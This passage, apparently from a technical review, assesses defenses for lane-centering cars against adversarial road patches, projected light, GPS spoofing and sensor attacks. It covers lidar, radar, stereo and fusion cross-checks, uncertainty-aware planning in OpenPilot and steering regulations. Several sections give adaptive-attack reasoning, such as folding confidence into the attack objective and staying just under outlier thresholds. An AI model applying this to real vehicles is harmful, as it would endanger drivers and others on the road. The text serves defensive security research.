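An attacker who falsifies the camera's lane and the car's position consistently can keep the residual near zero. LD3's designers acknowledge that this would defeat their defense in principle, but they did not test it. They argue that it would be very hard in practice, since FusionRipper has to wait for a moment when the position estimate is vulnerable, while a road patch has to be in place beforehand. LD3 turns itself off where the road has no lane lines, but in their analysis of 1,813 starting points for FusionRipper attacks, only 15 attacks (0.8%) succeeded in such places, and the attacker can't choose to strike there either.

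Coordination is even harder because a road patch moves the car quickly. To hide a 0.7 m shift to the right, the attacker has to move the estimated position 0.7 m to the left of the true one at the same rate. Apollo uses GPS only once a second, and Shen and colleagues found that the first false GPS position could move the estimate by at most about 6 cm. An average patch attack would be over before spoofing could hide it, unless the spoofing had already taken control of the estimate. In that case, the camera and the map would probably disagree before the car reached the patch.

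These arguments are weaker for cars that have no lidar to correct a false GPS position. They also assume the visual attack is fixed to the ground. Sun and colleagues' JackZebra attack used a screen on a moving vehicle, and an attacker could in principle switch on such a screen at the moment spoofing takes effect. JackZebra targeted a network that plans a path directly from images, so it is not known whether a screen could bend a detected lane precisely enough to match a false position.

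## Cross-checks from lidar, radar, other cameras and surrounding vehicles

A car can also check the detected lane against its other sensors, which requires neither a surveyed map nor a satellite signal. This helps only if the two sources are independent, meaning that a marking that fools the lane detection network doesn't also fool the second source. Reliability in ordinary driving doesn't guarantee independence, since two cameras that each find the lane 99.9% of the time may still both be fooled by the same false line.

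### What the Camry's safety features missed

The Camry test by Sato and colleagues shows what can happen when a car has no independent measurement of the lane. OpenPilot supplied lane centering, lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control, while the 2019 car's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking stayed on. When a recorded false lane replaced the network's output, the car hit the cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It did not touch them in ten runs without the attack.

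Lane departure warning used the same false lane lines as the steering and stayed silent, and adaptive cruise control did nothing because there was no vehicle ahead. Collision warning and emergency braking didn't use the lane lines. They look for obstacles in the car's path, and boxes beside the lane are in that path only once the car is heading out of its lane. The collision warning therefore came late, on average 0.46 seconds before impact in the five runs where it sounded. The car didn't brake automatically, and Sato and colleagues found a likely reason in the owner's manual: automatic braking activates only when a collision is extremely likely.

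Braking when the warning came would not have prevented the crash. The car was then 5.8 m from the boxes and travelling at 45 km/h, so even braking at 8 m/s², it would have hit them at 29 km/h. The boxes may have made the safety features look somewhat worse than they are, since dry cardboard reflects radar weakly and a steel barrier might have triggered them sooner.

A useful cross-check has to measure the lane or the road edge before the car leaves the lane. Sato and colleagues suggested lidar for this but didn't test it. No published test seems to compare the lane detected by the camera with lidar, radar, side cameras, stereo depth or the paths of other vehicles while an adversarial road marking is in view. The accuracy figures for these methods come from ordinary driving.

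### Lidar: reflective paint and curbs

Lidar measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return, and it also measures how much light comes back. Road paint contains glass beads that reflect light strongly, so lane lines stand out from the asphalt. According to *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022), newer scanners also output reflectivity, a property of the surface that doesn't change with distance or lighting. The angle of the surface still affects the reading, according to *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021).

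An ordinary lane detection network can use lidar intensity measurements once software has turned them into an image. *Cyclops* (2026) trained copies of LaneATT on camera images and on lidar intensity images of the same roads. The lidar version was 93.3 to 96.1% accurate in all lighting conditions, while the camera version reached 96.5% in bright light but only 71.2% in near darkness. Lidar therefore seems better at detecting patterns on the road than Sato and colleagues suggested in their paper on LaneGuard, where they argued that sensors other than cameras can hardly detect them. However, accuracy scores are weak evidence about steering, and LaneATT was the least robust of four networks in closed-loop tests with camera images.

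Lidar can also produce a top-down map of the road. In *LIE*, Mazumder and Flohr (2026) trained a network to do this without any camera. The table compares how well the maps overlap with the true lines in a 60 by 30 m area around the car, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Sensors | Lane dividers | Road boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best camera network | 58.6 | 59.0 |
| Lidar only | 61.0 | 66.3 |
| Best network with both | 68.8 | 71.9 |

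Many of the test drives took place in the same areas as the training drives, so these results may overstate how useful lidar would be as a second source elsewhere. When Mazumder and Flohr tested their network in areas absent from its training, its score for lane dividers fell from 57.8 to 27.1. This score uses a different measure from the earlier results and counts a line as correct if it is within 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m of the true one. Camera networks also did worse in new areas. A car that compared a lidar map with a camera map in an unfamiliar city would probably raise many false alarms.

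Lidar also samples distant lines sparsely. If a 32-beam scanner is 1.8 m above the road and its beams are 1.33° apart, one beam may hit the road at 20 m and the next at 27 m. A 3 m dash can fall between those points, so the software has to combine several scans.

How well lidar can expose an attack depends on the material of the marking:

- **Projected lines and strips of sunlight** don't change the road's reflectivity. The sunlight pattern in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* should therefore leave no line in the lidar data.
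- **A dirty road patch** may hide the real lines from lidar. Wherever the patch covers a lane line, Sato and colleagues' design reproduces that line on the patch, but a printed line has no glass beads. The lidar might then find no line at all, just as it would where paint is worn. The printed stains may look stronger or weaker to lidar than to a camera, depending on how the ink reflects infrared light.
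- **Road paint with glass beads, or reflective tape,** gives a false line the same strong reflection as a real one. Lidar would then confirm the error.

Curbs and barriers are harder to fake than lane markings because lidar measures their height. Flat markings don't change a curb's position, so comparing the shape of the detected lane with the curb would also work against well-painted false lines. But many highways have no curb, and at exits and bus bays the curb leads away from the lane even when the markings are genuine.

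### Radar: guardrails, fences and bushes

Radar doesn't detect paint or ink, so a flat road marking can't directly change its measurements. It also can't detect real lane lines, so it has to rely on guardrails, fences and bushes at the side of the road.

Kingery and Song (2023), in *Road Boundary Estimation Using Sparse Automotive Radar Inputs*, did this with an ordinary car radar, which supplies only a few scattered points per measurement. They describe each road edge as a circular arc or a straight line:

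β₁(x² + y²) + β₂x + β₃y + β₄ = 0

where x and y are positions relative to the radar, and β₁ = 0 gives a straight line. The software first uses the car's motion to predict where the previous arcs should now be. It then estimates how likely each radar point is to belong to each arc or to clutter, adjusts the arcs accordingly, and proposes new ones for points that no arc explains. Finally, it selects the nearest arc on each side. The average error was at most 11 cm, although clutter and side roads could mislead the method.

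An error of 11 cm would be small enough for a sharp false bend to stand out beside a straight guardrail. The gentlest dangerous bend would be hard to distinguish from normal error, as it is with a lane-level map, because it shifts the lane by only 21 cm 40 m ahead.

More advanced radar also measures height, so it can distinguish a fence from an overhead sign. *Road Boundary Detection Using 4D mmWave Radar for Autonomous Driving* (Wu and Noh, 2025) trains a network to identify radar points on the road edge. The network classified 93% of points correctly on 3,057 test frames from real drives. Across frames, the median was 0.023 m for the average error of a frame's points and 2.34 m for the error of its worst point.

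The smaller figure may understate the radar's error in locating the fence. Wu and Noh compared the detected edge points with the true ones, and both sets appear to come from the same radar measurement. A correctly chosen point would then have an error of zero even if the radar had measured the fence in the wrong place. The 2.34 m error is more relevant to false alarms, because a single stray point that far off could bend the estimated edge.

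Radar has no reference on a road with open fields on both sides, and a row of parked trucks can hide a guardrail. Kingery and Song mention proposals to build radar reflectors into roads. These would provide a reference that paint can't alter, though an attacker could add reflectors too.

### Side, rear and surround cameras

Side cameras can measure the distance to the lane line directly beside the car. A dirty road patch leaves the real lines visible, and its pattern is designed for the front camera's view, so a side camera would probably still find the line in the right place. But like comparing lateral offsets with a map, this check would detect a problem only after the car had moved sideways.

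A rear camera records road the car has already driven over. Until the car reaches the patch, this view contains only real lines, so the software could extend them forward and compare them with the lane ahead. But the comparison can't distinguish a false bend from a real one that begins in front of the car. Neither kind of camera helps much against a long painted line, a projection or a strip of sunlight, because all the cameras record the same false line.

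Attacks on networks that build a map from six cameras around the car give some indication of how much extra views help. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* tested a vehicle with six cameras in eight places where one side of the road turned off. A flashlight at the roadside made the network map a straight road in all eight, and a printed patch 1 m square did so in seven. In one of these places, the network had missed the turn without any attack. On recorded drives, the attack also raised the average path error of VAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images, from 0.77 m to about 3.7 m.

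These attacks were not on the road itself, but they show that cameras covering all directions are not independent sources when one network processes all six images together. When Hu and colleagues attacked a second road edge as well as the first, the share of scenes with an unreachable destination rose from 41.7% to 53.0%. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) reports that particular shadows and road textures can also reliably degrade such maps at chosen places.

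### Stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and calculates depth from how far each point shifts between them:

Z = fB / d

Here Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two lenses and d the shift, called the disparity. Stereo depth can locate curbs and barriers, but it can't tell a false line from a real one, because both are flat. Its errors grow quickly with distance. With a focal length of 900 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a point 20 m away has a disparity of 5.4 pixels, and a half-pixel error in disparity changes the estimated depth by about 2 m.

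Repeating patterns make stereo matching ambiguous, since one stripe looks like the next. With the same camera, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 10.8 pixels. If its pattern repeats every 7 pixels and the software matches each stripe with its neighbor, the measured disparity drops to 3.8 pixels and the object appears to be 28 m away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this kind of weakness into an attack that finely controls the measured depth without machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, simple repeating patterns moved obstacles up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system, and in simulation the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. The tests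 also covered three depth networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar. Existing defenses were ineffective, so they propose using the similarity scores from the matching step to find and suppress false depths.

Printed patterns can also fool depth networks. *DepthVanish* found that repeated textures work poorly as printed patches unless regular gaps separate them. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) presents textures that make an object blend into its background in the depth image. The attack in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) still produced an error above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in difficult conditions such as low light, where attacks that optimize every pixel had almost no effect. These studies all concern the depth of objects and surfaces, and it is unknown whether a pattern could shift a curb in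 the depth image by just enough to match a false lane.

### Vehicles ahead

Other drivers follow the real lane, so their paths could reveal a false one. The car would measure the position of the vehicle ahead several times a second, correct for its own motion, and join the positions into a track. If the track runs straight where the camera detects a bend, the camera's lane may be false.

This track is less precise than a lane line. An error of 0.3° in the measured direction shifts the estimated position of a vehicle 60 m ahead about 0.3 m to one side, and drivers also wander within their lanes or change lanes. The comparison therefore works better for sharp false bends than for gentle ones. It is also no longer an independent check if the vehicle ahead uses the same lane detection network and has just followed the same false lane.

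A more basic problem is that there may be no vehicle close enough. The dirty road patch attack targets cars with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead. At 29 m/s, that is 145 to 260 m, much too far for an accurate track. A closer vehicle would provide a track but also hide part of the patch.

Attackers can also use the vehicle ahead. Sato and colleagues cite an attack in which a patch on the back of a leading vehicle steers the following car out of its lane. Cars could instead exchange measurements by radio, which *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists as a defense against nearly all of them. This requires nearby cars to have compatible equipment and the receiving car to be able to trust their messages.

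### Voting and weighted averages

Software can combine the sources by voting, for example by taking the median. Suppose the road is straight, but a false bend makes the camera place the lane 0.40 m to the left at a distance of 20 m. Lidar places it 0.05 m to the left and radar 0.06 m to the right. The median is 0.05 m to the left, so the false value has almost no effect. If only one of three sources is corrupted, the median always lies between the two correct values.

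Majority voting among a camera, lidar and radar fails if two of them make the same error. For example, if a second camera replaces the radar and both cameras detect the same false bend, they outvote the lidar. Voting also fails where there is no guardrail for the radar to detect, because a disagreement between the camera and the lidar doesn't show which one is wrong.

Weighted fusion usually gives each source a weight based on its normal precision:

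w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of source i's error. (A Kalman filter applies the same principle over time.) If the camera's standard deviation is 5 cm and the lidar's is 10 cm, the camera gets a weight of 0.8. A false shift of 0.40 m in the camera's lane then moves the combined lane by 0.32 m, so the lidar removes only a fifth of the error.

The software could first reject any pair of measurements that differ by more than three standard deviations, here 34 cm. An adaptive attacker would keep the false shift at 33 cm, which still moves the combined lane by 26 cm, close to the 28.5 cm that takes the car to the lane line on a local road with 2.7 m lanes. The weights reflect precision in normal driving, but under attack the camera may be wrong by far more than its usual error and still report high confidence.

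### Learned fusion and the dominant sensor

Many recent networks combine sensor data before detecting anything. In bird's-eye-view fusion, the network converts camera images and lidar points into two grids of features, both seen from above, and merges them. Later layers then detect lanes or objects in the merged grid. This is often more accurate than combining each sensor's detections, but it leaves no explicit sensor weights or disagreements between sensors for an engineer to check.

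Training rewards the network for using whichever sensor is most informative, which for lanes is often the camera. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) switched off the cameras of two mapping networks that also used lidar. Although the lidar data was intact, the accuracy score fell by 40.0% for MapTR and by 68.9% for HIMap. Mazumder and Flohr mapped lanes about as well with lidar alone as others had with cameras, so the lidar data probably contained enough information, but the two fusion networks had not learned to map lanes without the camera.

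The test closest to an attack on lane perception is in *Asymmetry Vulnerability*, which attacked the mapping network GeMap with and without lidar in 100 scenes. Its flashlight and patch attacks affected only the cameras. A destination counts as unreachable if the false map blocks the route, and a path counts as unsafe if it crosses the real edge of the road.

| Result | Attack | Cameras only | Cameras and lidar |
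|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable destinations | Flashlight | 19% → 36% | 15% → 27% |
| Unreachable destinations | Patch | 19% → 39% | 15% → 26% |
| Unsafe paths | Flashlight | 10% → 26% | 10% → 18% |
| Unsafe paths | Patch | 10% → 21% | 10% → 16% |

Lidar reduced the increase by 30 to 50%, which is useful but much less than one would expect from an independent sensor that the attack didn't affect.

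In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked object detectors through the camera alone. One experiment simulated a patch on the road and measured how well six camera-lidar networks detected nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for a network called BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 for BEVFusion-MIT. The other four networks and a camera-only network were practically unaffected. Two of the six camera-lidar networks were therefore no safer against a road patch than a network without lidar.

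The four unaffected networks are less reassuring for lane detection than they seem. Cheng and colleagues mapped which parts of the image mattered most to each network and found that these four depended mainly on the objects themselves. When the patch was on the object, all six networks failed, and average confidence in the target fell from 0.728 to 0.156. In lane detection, the road surface is the object, so a patch on the road is more like a patch on the object.

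Attackers can also target the lidar. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) added a few dozen false laser points in line with real objects and compromised five fusion models, including ones that combine the sensors only at the tracking stage. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) hid cars from a fusion model by adding false points above their roofs.

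Attacking both sensors can be more effective than attacking one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), an attack on the fusion network EPNet succeeded in 5.9% of cases through lidar alone and in 63.2% through lidar and camera together. In earlier work, attacks on a comparable lidar-only network had succeeded in 32.3% of cases. The camera protected EPNet against lidar attacks but also gave attackers a second sensor to target.

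### Cost and new attack routes

In 2021, Sato and colleagues reported that a suitable lidar cost at least $4,000 and that ordinary cars with lane centering generally didn't have one. Lidar has become much cheaper since then, and a growing number of new cars have it, particularly in China. Price is now a weaker objection, although it still matters for inexpensive cars, and cheaper lidar doesn't help cars already on the road without it. Many cars already have radar for adaptive cruise control and extra cameras for parking. Using them to check the lane would mainly require software, provided that the carmaker can access their raw measurements and the cameras are sharp enough.

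Each new sensor gives attackers another target, but how much this matters depends on how the car uses the sensor. If a fusion network uses both lidar and camera data to steer, false lidar points could in principle change the car's path. If the lidar only checks the lane detected by the camera, an attack on the lidar alone can cause a false alarm but can't change the path. To steer the car unnoticed, an attacker would have to make both sensors detect the same false lane.

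Fooling a lidar reflectivity check with projected lines or dirty road patches would be considerably harder than fooling the camera. With a painted line, adding glass beads may be enough, so lidar reflectivity should not be the only check. Where the road has a curb or guardrail, it would still contradict the painted line.

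## Planning a path when the lane estimate is uncertain

Maps and extra sensors can correct a false lane, but many cars have neither a lane-level map nor lidar. A car that steers by one camera can still limit the harm if its planning software allows for errors in the lane estimate. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues did this for OpenPilot. When the lane detection network's output becomes uncertain, their system slows the car and plans a cautious path between the possible positions of the lane lines, without trying to find the true lane.

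### Lane confidence as an attack signal

In *WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) recorded OpenPilot's lane-line confidence scores in a closed-loop simulation as a car approached a dirty road patch 40 m ahead. Confidence in both lines dropped sharply after the car had travelled about 30 m, before it began to drift. At 20 m/s, the remaining 10 m would give half a second of warning. The scores stayed fairly stable when there was no patch or the pattern was too weak to move the car.

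OpenPilot's planner at the time averaged the two lane lines with a driving path that the network predicted separately, and it already shifted weight to that path when confidence in the lines was low. This did not help because the patch had bent the predicted path as well, and the car still left its lane.

### From uncertainty to a cautious path

Jiao and colleagues estimate two kinds of uncertainty for each point on a lane line. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the image, and the network predicts it as a variance, σ²_data. The training loss for a point is

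(log σ²_data)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²_data)

where y is the true position and μ the predicted one. A large variance softens the penalty for an error but increases the first term. For any given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict how wrong it is likely to be. It learns this only from ordinary images, however.

Model uncertainty is high where the network has seen too little similar training data. To estimate it, the system runs the network 20 times on the same frame with dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of the units in certain layers. If run t places the point at μ_t and the average over all T = 20 runs is μ̄, then

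σ²_model = (1/T) Σ_t (μ_t − μ̄)²

σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data

For example, standard deviations of 0.3 m for the data and 0.4 m for the model give a total of 0.5 m. The system processed about 20 frames a second even with the repeated runs.

When confidence falls below a threshold, the system takes these steps:

1. From the last seven frames (0.35 seconds), choose the lane estimate with the highest confidence.
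2. Narrow the lane by moving each point of both lines inward by σ_total, then fit a curve to each line. Points with less data uncertainty count more.
3. Average the two narrowed lines, with more weight on the less uncertain one.
4. Blend the result with OpenPilot's original path. If the confidence is 0.2, the original path gets a weight of 0.2 and the cautious path 0.8.
5. Brake if the car is going too fast, and choose a steering angle that follows the blended path. A penalty that grows exponentially keeps the car away from the narrowed lines.

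(The paper's pseudocode prints the confidence condition the wrong way round, so that the cautious path would apply when confidence is high. The text makes the intention clear.)

Uncertainty grows with distance, so the narrowed lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a rough triangle. The weights in step 3 are

w_left = S_right / (S_left + S_right)

w_right = S_left / (S_left + S_right)

where S_left and S_right are the sums of σ_total along each line.

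This weighting might let an attacker push a car to the left just by making the right line hard to detect, a side effect that the paper does not discuss. Suppose the right line of a 3.6 m lane is three times as uncertain as the left one at every point. The left line then gets a weight of 0.75, and the cautious path runs 0.9 m from the left line and 2.7 m from the right. That path is 0.9 m left of center, and a car reaches the line at 0.735 m. The original path and the steering penalty would partly counteract this shift.

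### Results in simulation and on recorded images

Jiao and colleagues tested the system closed-loop in the LGSVL driving simulator at 20 m/s. They varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels that the attack could change. The original OpenPilot deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m and the new system by 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91%. A centered car that deviates by 0.4 m stays inside a highway lane, but not inside a 2.7 m wide local lane.

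The 66.8% reduction on recorded highway images still left a deviation of roughly half a meter. The recording fixed the car's speed, so this improvement came from planning, not braking. The simulator results include both effects, which the paper does not separate.

The recorded highway was also straight. A bend would be a harder test, because the distant points that show where the road turns are the most uncertain.

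### Confident errors, long patches and needless braking

The patches in these tests were not adaptive. The confidence score is an output of the network that the attacker already optimizes against, so an adaptive attacker could simply add it to the objective:

max_δ [ D(δ) + λ Σ_t c_t(δ) ]

Here δ is the pattern on the patch, D the lateral deviation it causes, c_t the lane confidence in frame t, and λ the weight that balances the two goals. If confidence stays above the threshold, the planner does not use the variances and the car is as vulnerable as before.

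Nobody seems to have tried this attack. The extra goal might reduce the deviation, but networks can assign high confidence to false lines. The small stickers that Jing and colleagues put on the road made a Tesla's network detect a strong line. A well-painted false line should also get a high confidence score.

The seven-frame memory helps only briefly. One of the test patches was 96 m long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at 20 m/s. If confidence stays low for 0.35 seconds, every stored frame comes from the attack, and choosing the best of them no longer recovers an earlier, correct lane. The system then depends on the narrowed lane and the brakes.

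Braking is risky when the alarm is false. Worn paint, snow and glare can also lower lane confidence, and Jiao and colleagues do not report how often confidence would fall below their threshold in ordinary driving. Suppose another car follows 20 m behind at 20 m/s, and its driver takes 1.25 seconds to react. That car travels 25 m before it starts to slow, so it will hit the car in front if both brake equally hard to a stop. LD3 also stops the car in its lane, but only after the map and the camera disagree.

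An attacker can probably cause such braking more easily than they can steer the car, because the pattern only has to make the network's lane estimate uncertain for a short time.

### From lane lines to a driving path

OpenPilot no longer uses the design that this defense relies on. Its developer, the company comma.ai, has gradually replaced lane lines with a network that learns from human driving where the car should go:

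- In 2021, comma.ai began shipping networks that plan a path without reference to lane lines, as it recounts in *openpilot 0.11* (2026).
- In July 2022, version 0.8.15 made this the default, and the positions of lane lines stopped affecting the steering.
- Version 0.9.0 added an experimental mode in which the network also chooses the speed, according to *openpilot 0.9.0*.
- In version 0.9.6, the network began to output a desired curvature directly. *openpilot 0.9.7* reports that feeding the previous curvature back into the network made its path smoother.
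- In 2025, version 0.10 introduced a world model, a network that predicts how the road scene will change after each action. *openpilot 0.10* explains that an optimization program had previously supervised the training.
- In 2026, version 0.11 shipped a driving network that comma.ai had trained entirely on video and driving plans from a world model. The software still detects lane lines, but only to display them.

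A network that outputs a path can use curbs, parked cars and anything else that helps predict what a human driver would do, which may make it less sensitive to a false line. But people steer by lane lines, so a network that imitates them will probably use the lines too.

The road test of the sunlight attack supports this. The test used a Comma 3X, which went on sale in 2023, after OpenPilot had stopped steering by lane lines, so the strips of light probably fooled a network that outputs a path.

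The training for version 0.11 also includes random disturbances to the steering, so that the network learns to recover from them. This could help a car return to its lane after passing a patch. But while the patch is in view, the network may steer back to the wrong path, and random disturbances do not prepare it for an optimized pattern.

### Defenses that still apply to a path

Replacing lane lines with a path takes away the input of some defenses but leaves others almost unchanged.

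| Defense | Use with a path-output network |
|---|---|
| Filtering or masking the image | Unchanged, because it acts before the network |
| Adversarial training | Possible, if the training attack bends the path |
| Checking each line for real paint | No longer possible, because a path has no paint along it |
| Checks on lane width and parallel lines | No longer possible |
| Curvature limits | Apply directly, but must allow for lane changes and turns at junctions |
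| Tracking over time | Harder, because the path changes whenever the car is off center |
| Comparison with a map | The path's shape can still be checked, but the camera's lateral offset is missing |
| Lidar and radar | Can still show that the path crosses a curb or guardrail |
| Lane confidence | No longer describes the output that steers the car |

A carmaker could keep a lane detection network just to check the planned path. OpenPilot's displayed lane lines might work for this. But if the path and the lane lines depend on the same image features, one adversarial marking can corrupt both.

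### False curvature in OpenPilot

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tested version 0.9.7 of the system in the MetaDrive simulator. The researchers changed the network's desired curvature by 3% while the car drove over the patch area, rather than optimizing a patch. Based on earlier attacks, they equate this with a steering change of up to 10°. In every run without a safety response, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

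Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor prevented 41% of these accidents, and a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48%. The braking result depends on traffic, because every scenario had a slower vehicle ahead that could trigger the brakes. Even without an attack, OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs in this simulator.

The researchers also tried a learned fallback, a small recurrent network that predicted the right steering and acceleration from the last 0.2 seconds of driving. It took over when the accumulated difference between its output and OpenPilot's became too large. It prevented 40% of the accidents caused by false curvature, even though it received correct sensor data throughout the test.

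In another test, the attack falsified only the distance to the vehicle ahead. The fallback then prevented nearly all rear-end collisions, but the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. A fallback therefore needs testing on its own before it takes over the steering.

These experiments show how a false curvature affects the car, but not whether a road patch can produce one in the newer network. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) optimized patches against OpenPilot's network, but placed them on the vehicle ahead to distort the network's estimate of its distance. The distance errors were largest within 20 m.

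### A GPS rule that overrode the attack

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Two, TCP and NEAT, predict a series of points for the car to follow. The third, Rails, outputs driving commands directly. The attacker knew each network's weights but not the rules and controllers around it.

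Patches on the road made all three systems stop the car. Steering attacks on TCP and NEAT failed at first, even though the patches changed the direction that the networks predicted. In both systems, if the predicted points lead too far away from the next GPS point on the route, the car steers toward the GPS point instead. When Wong and colleagues replaced the network's direction with a constant left turn, the car still stayed in its lane.

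The patch took the car out of its lane when TCP's rule was switched off, but NEAT's controller still resisted the patch without the rule. Wong and colleagues calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

This is good evidence that a simple check on the finished path can stop an attack that has already fooled the network. But the test used only two locations, and the attacker did not design the patches to evade the check. A false path that stays close enough to the GPS route would not trigger it. Ordinary GPS is also so inaccurate that steering toward a GPS point could take a real car out of its lane.

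### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many recent planners score a fixed set of candidate paths and select the best one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS, which choose among 4,096 to 16,384 candidates. One attack changed each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The other placed a simulated patch on a vehicle 5 to 10 m away. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision that was the self-driving car's fault.

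| Planner | Pixel attack | Optimized patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 1.3% → 2.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 9.3% → 9.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 2.6% → 2.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.7% → 0.7% |

Collision rates are more informative here than the paper's "attack success rate", which counts any drop in the driving score. Even random patches succeeded in 42 to 55% of cases by that measure. The patches hardly changed how often the car left the road, but they were on vehicles, so this result is weak evidence about patches on the road surface.

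Bouzidi and colleagues explain the weakness by the small differences between scores. Let m be the gap between the score of the selected safe path and that of a dangerous one. If the attack changes the image features by an amount Δ and each score by at most LΔ, the dangerous path can overtake the safe one only if

2LΔ > m

The paper treats this condition as sufficient for an attack, but it is only necessary, because the scores may change by less than LΔ or in a harmless direction. An attack with 2LΔ < m therefore cannot change the selection. Training the planner to keep larger gaps between scores could make it more robust, which the paper suggests but does not test.

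The paper tested three image filters against the pixel attack. Smoothing lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44% to 27% in one set of scenes, while random noise and color changes helped less. For the GTRS planners, no filter lowered the rate by more than about three percentage points, and some raised it slightly. Such filters usually work best against small pixel changes, so the results are discouraging for defending against larger patches.

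Bouzidi and colleagues recommend putting a geometric or physical safety check between the planner and the steering, one that does not depend on a trained network. They did not test such a check, but the GPS rule in TCP is a simple example.

### Persistent errors in vision-language driving models

Fernandez and colleagues also measured how long their attacks on vision-language driving models lasted. In the billboard test and a similar one at a pedestrian crossing, the models gave wrong recommendations for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or roughly three to four seconds with frames half a second apart.

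Fernandez and colleagues argue that requiring three to five frames to agree would fail because the errors last longer than that, though they did not test a defense. Such a rule would also delay correct reactions by one to two seconds at this frame rate.

Comparing a model's recommendation with its own description of the scene might work better. Under the billboard attack, the models still mentioned the concrete barrier beside the road in 48 to 58% of frames and recommended turning toward it in 76 to 82%. Each model's two shares add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least 27% of frames. Software could reject a turn toward a barrier that the model has just described, although an adaptive attacker would also try to keep the barrier out of the description.

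## Limits on steering and lateral acceleration

Even a cautious planner can output a dangerous path. The last defense is a set of limits on steering that apply whatever the planned path is. These limits don't use the camera, so a marking on the road can't loosen them. But they also don't account for where the lane is, so they apply equally to false bends and real ones. They can only make the car leave its lane more slowly, which helps if it gives the driver time to take over.

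Engineers limit the torque (twisting force) that the motor applies to the steering, the rate at which the steering angle changes, the car's lateral acceleration, and its lateral jerk, which is the rate of change of that acceleration. For small angles, and ignoring tire slip, the steering determines the acceleration a and the jerk j as follows:

a = v²δ / (nL)

j = v²δ′ / (nL)

Here v is the car's speed, δ is the steering wheel angle in radians, δ′ is its rate of change, n is the steering ratio and L is the wheelbase. The examples below use a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.7 m.

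### Regulations and standards

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane centering that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024), which took effect in September 2024, covers newer driver-assistance systems that go beyond Regulation 79. ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO, 2014), is a voluntary standard for lane-keeping assistance. The table gives the values for passenger cars.

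| Document | Lateral acceleration | Lateral jerk, averaged over half a second | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 (03 series of amendments) | at most 3 m/s² | at most 5 m/s³ | approval authority, before sale |
| UN Regulation 171 (original version) | manufacturer's declared value, at most 3 m/s² | at most 5 m/s³ | approval authority, before sale |
| ISO 11270 | at most 3 m/s² | should not exceed 5 m/s³ | nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |

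Regulators continue to amend both UN regulations. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a supplement to Regulation 79 that took effect in January 2024 and clarifies how drivers activate lane centering and automated lane changes. It also lists a supplement to Regulation 171 that was under review in spring 2026. The United States does not apply these regulations.

Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer declares a lateral acceleration up to which the system will keep the car in its lane, and the highest value it may declare is 3 m/s². This wording does not expressly forbid a higher lateral acceleration when the system steers by mistake. Regulation 79 is stricter, because the system may exceed its declared value by no more than 0.3 m/s² and may never exceed 3 m/s².

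For system mistakes, Regulation 171 relies mainly on a broader rule that the driver must be able to control whatever the system does, including when it fails. The design has to allow for the driver's reaction time. UNECE lists limited steering output as one way to keep the system controllable, alongside driver monitoring and adjusting the car's position in its lane. The manufacturer has to explain its approach to the approval authority, but the regulation sets no reaction time in seconds and no maximum lateral deviation.

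### Limits inside the car

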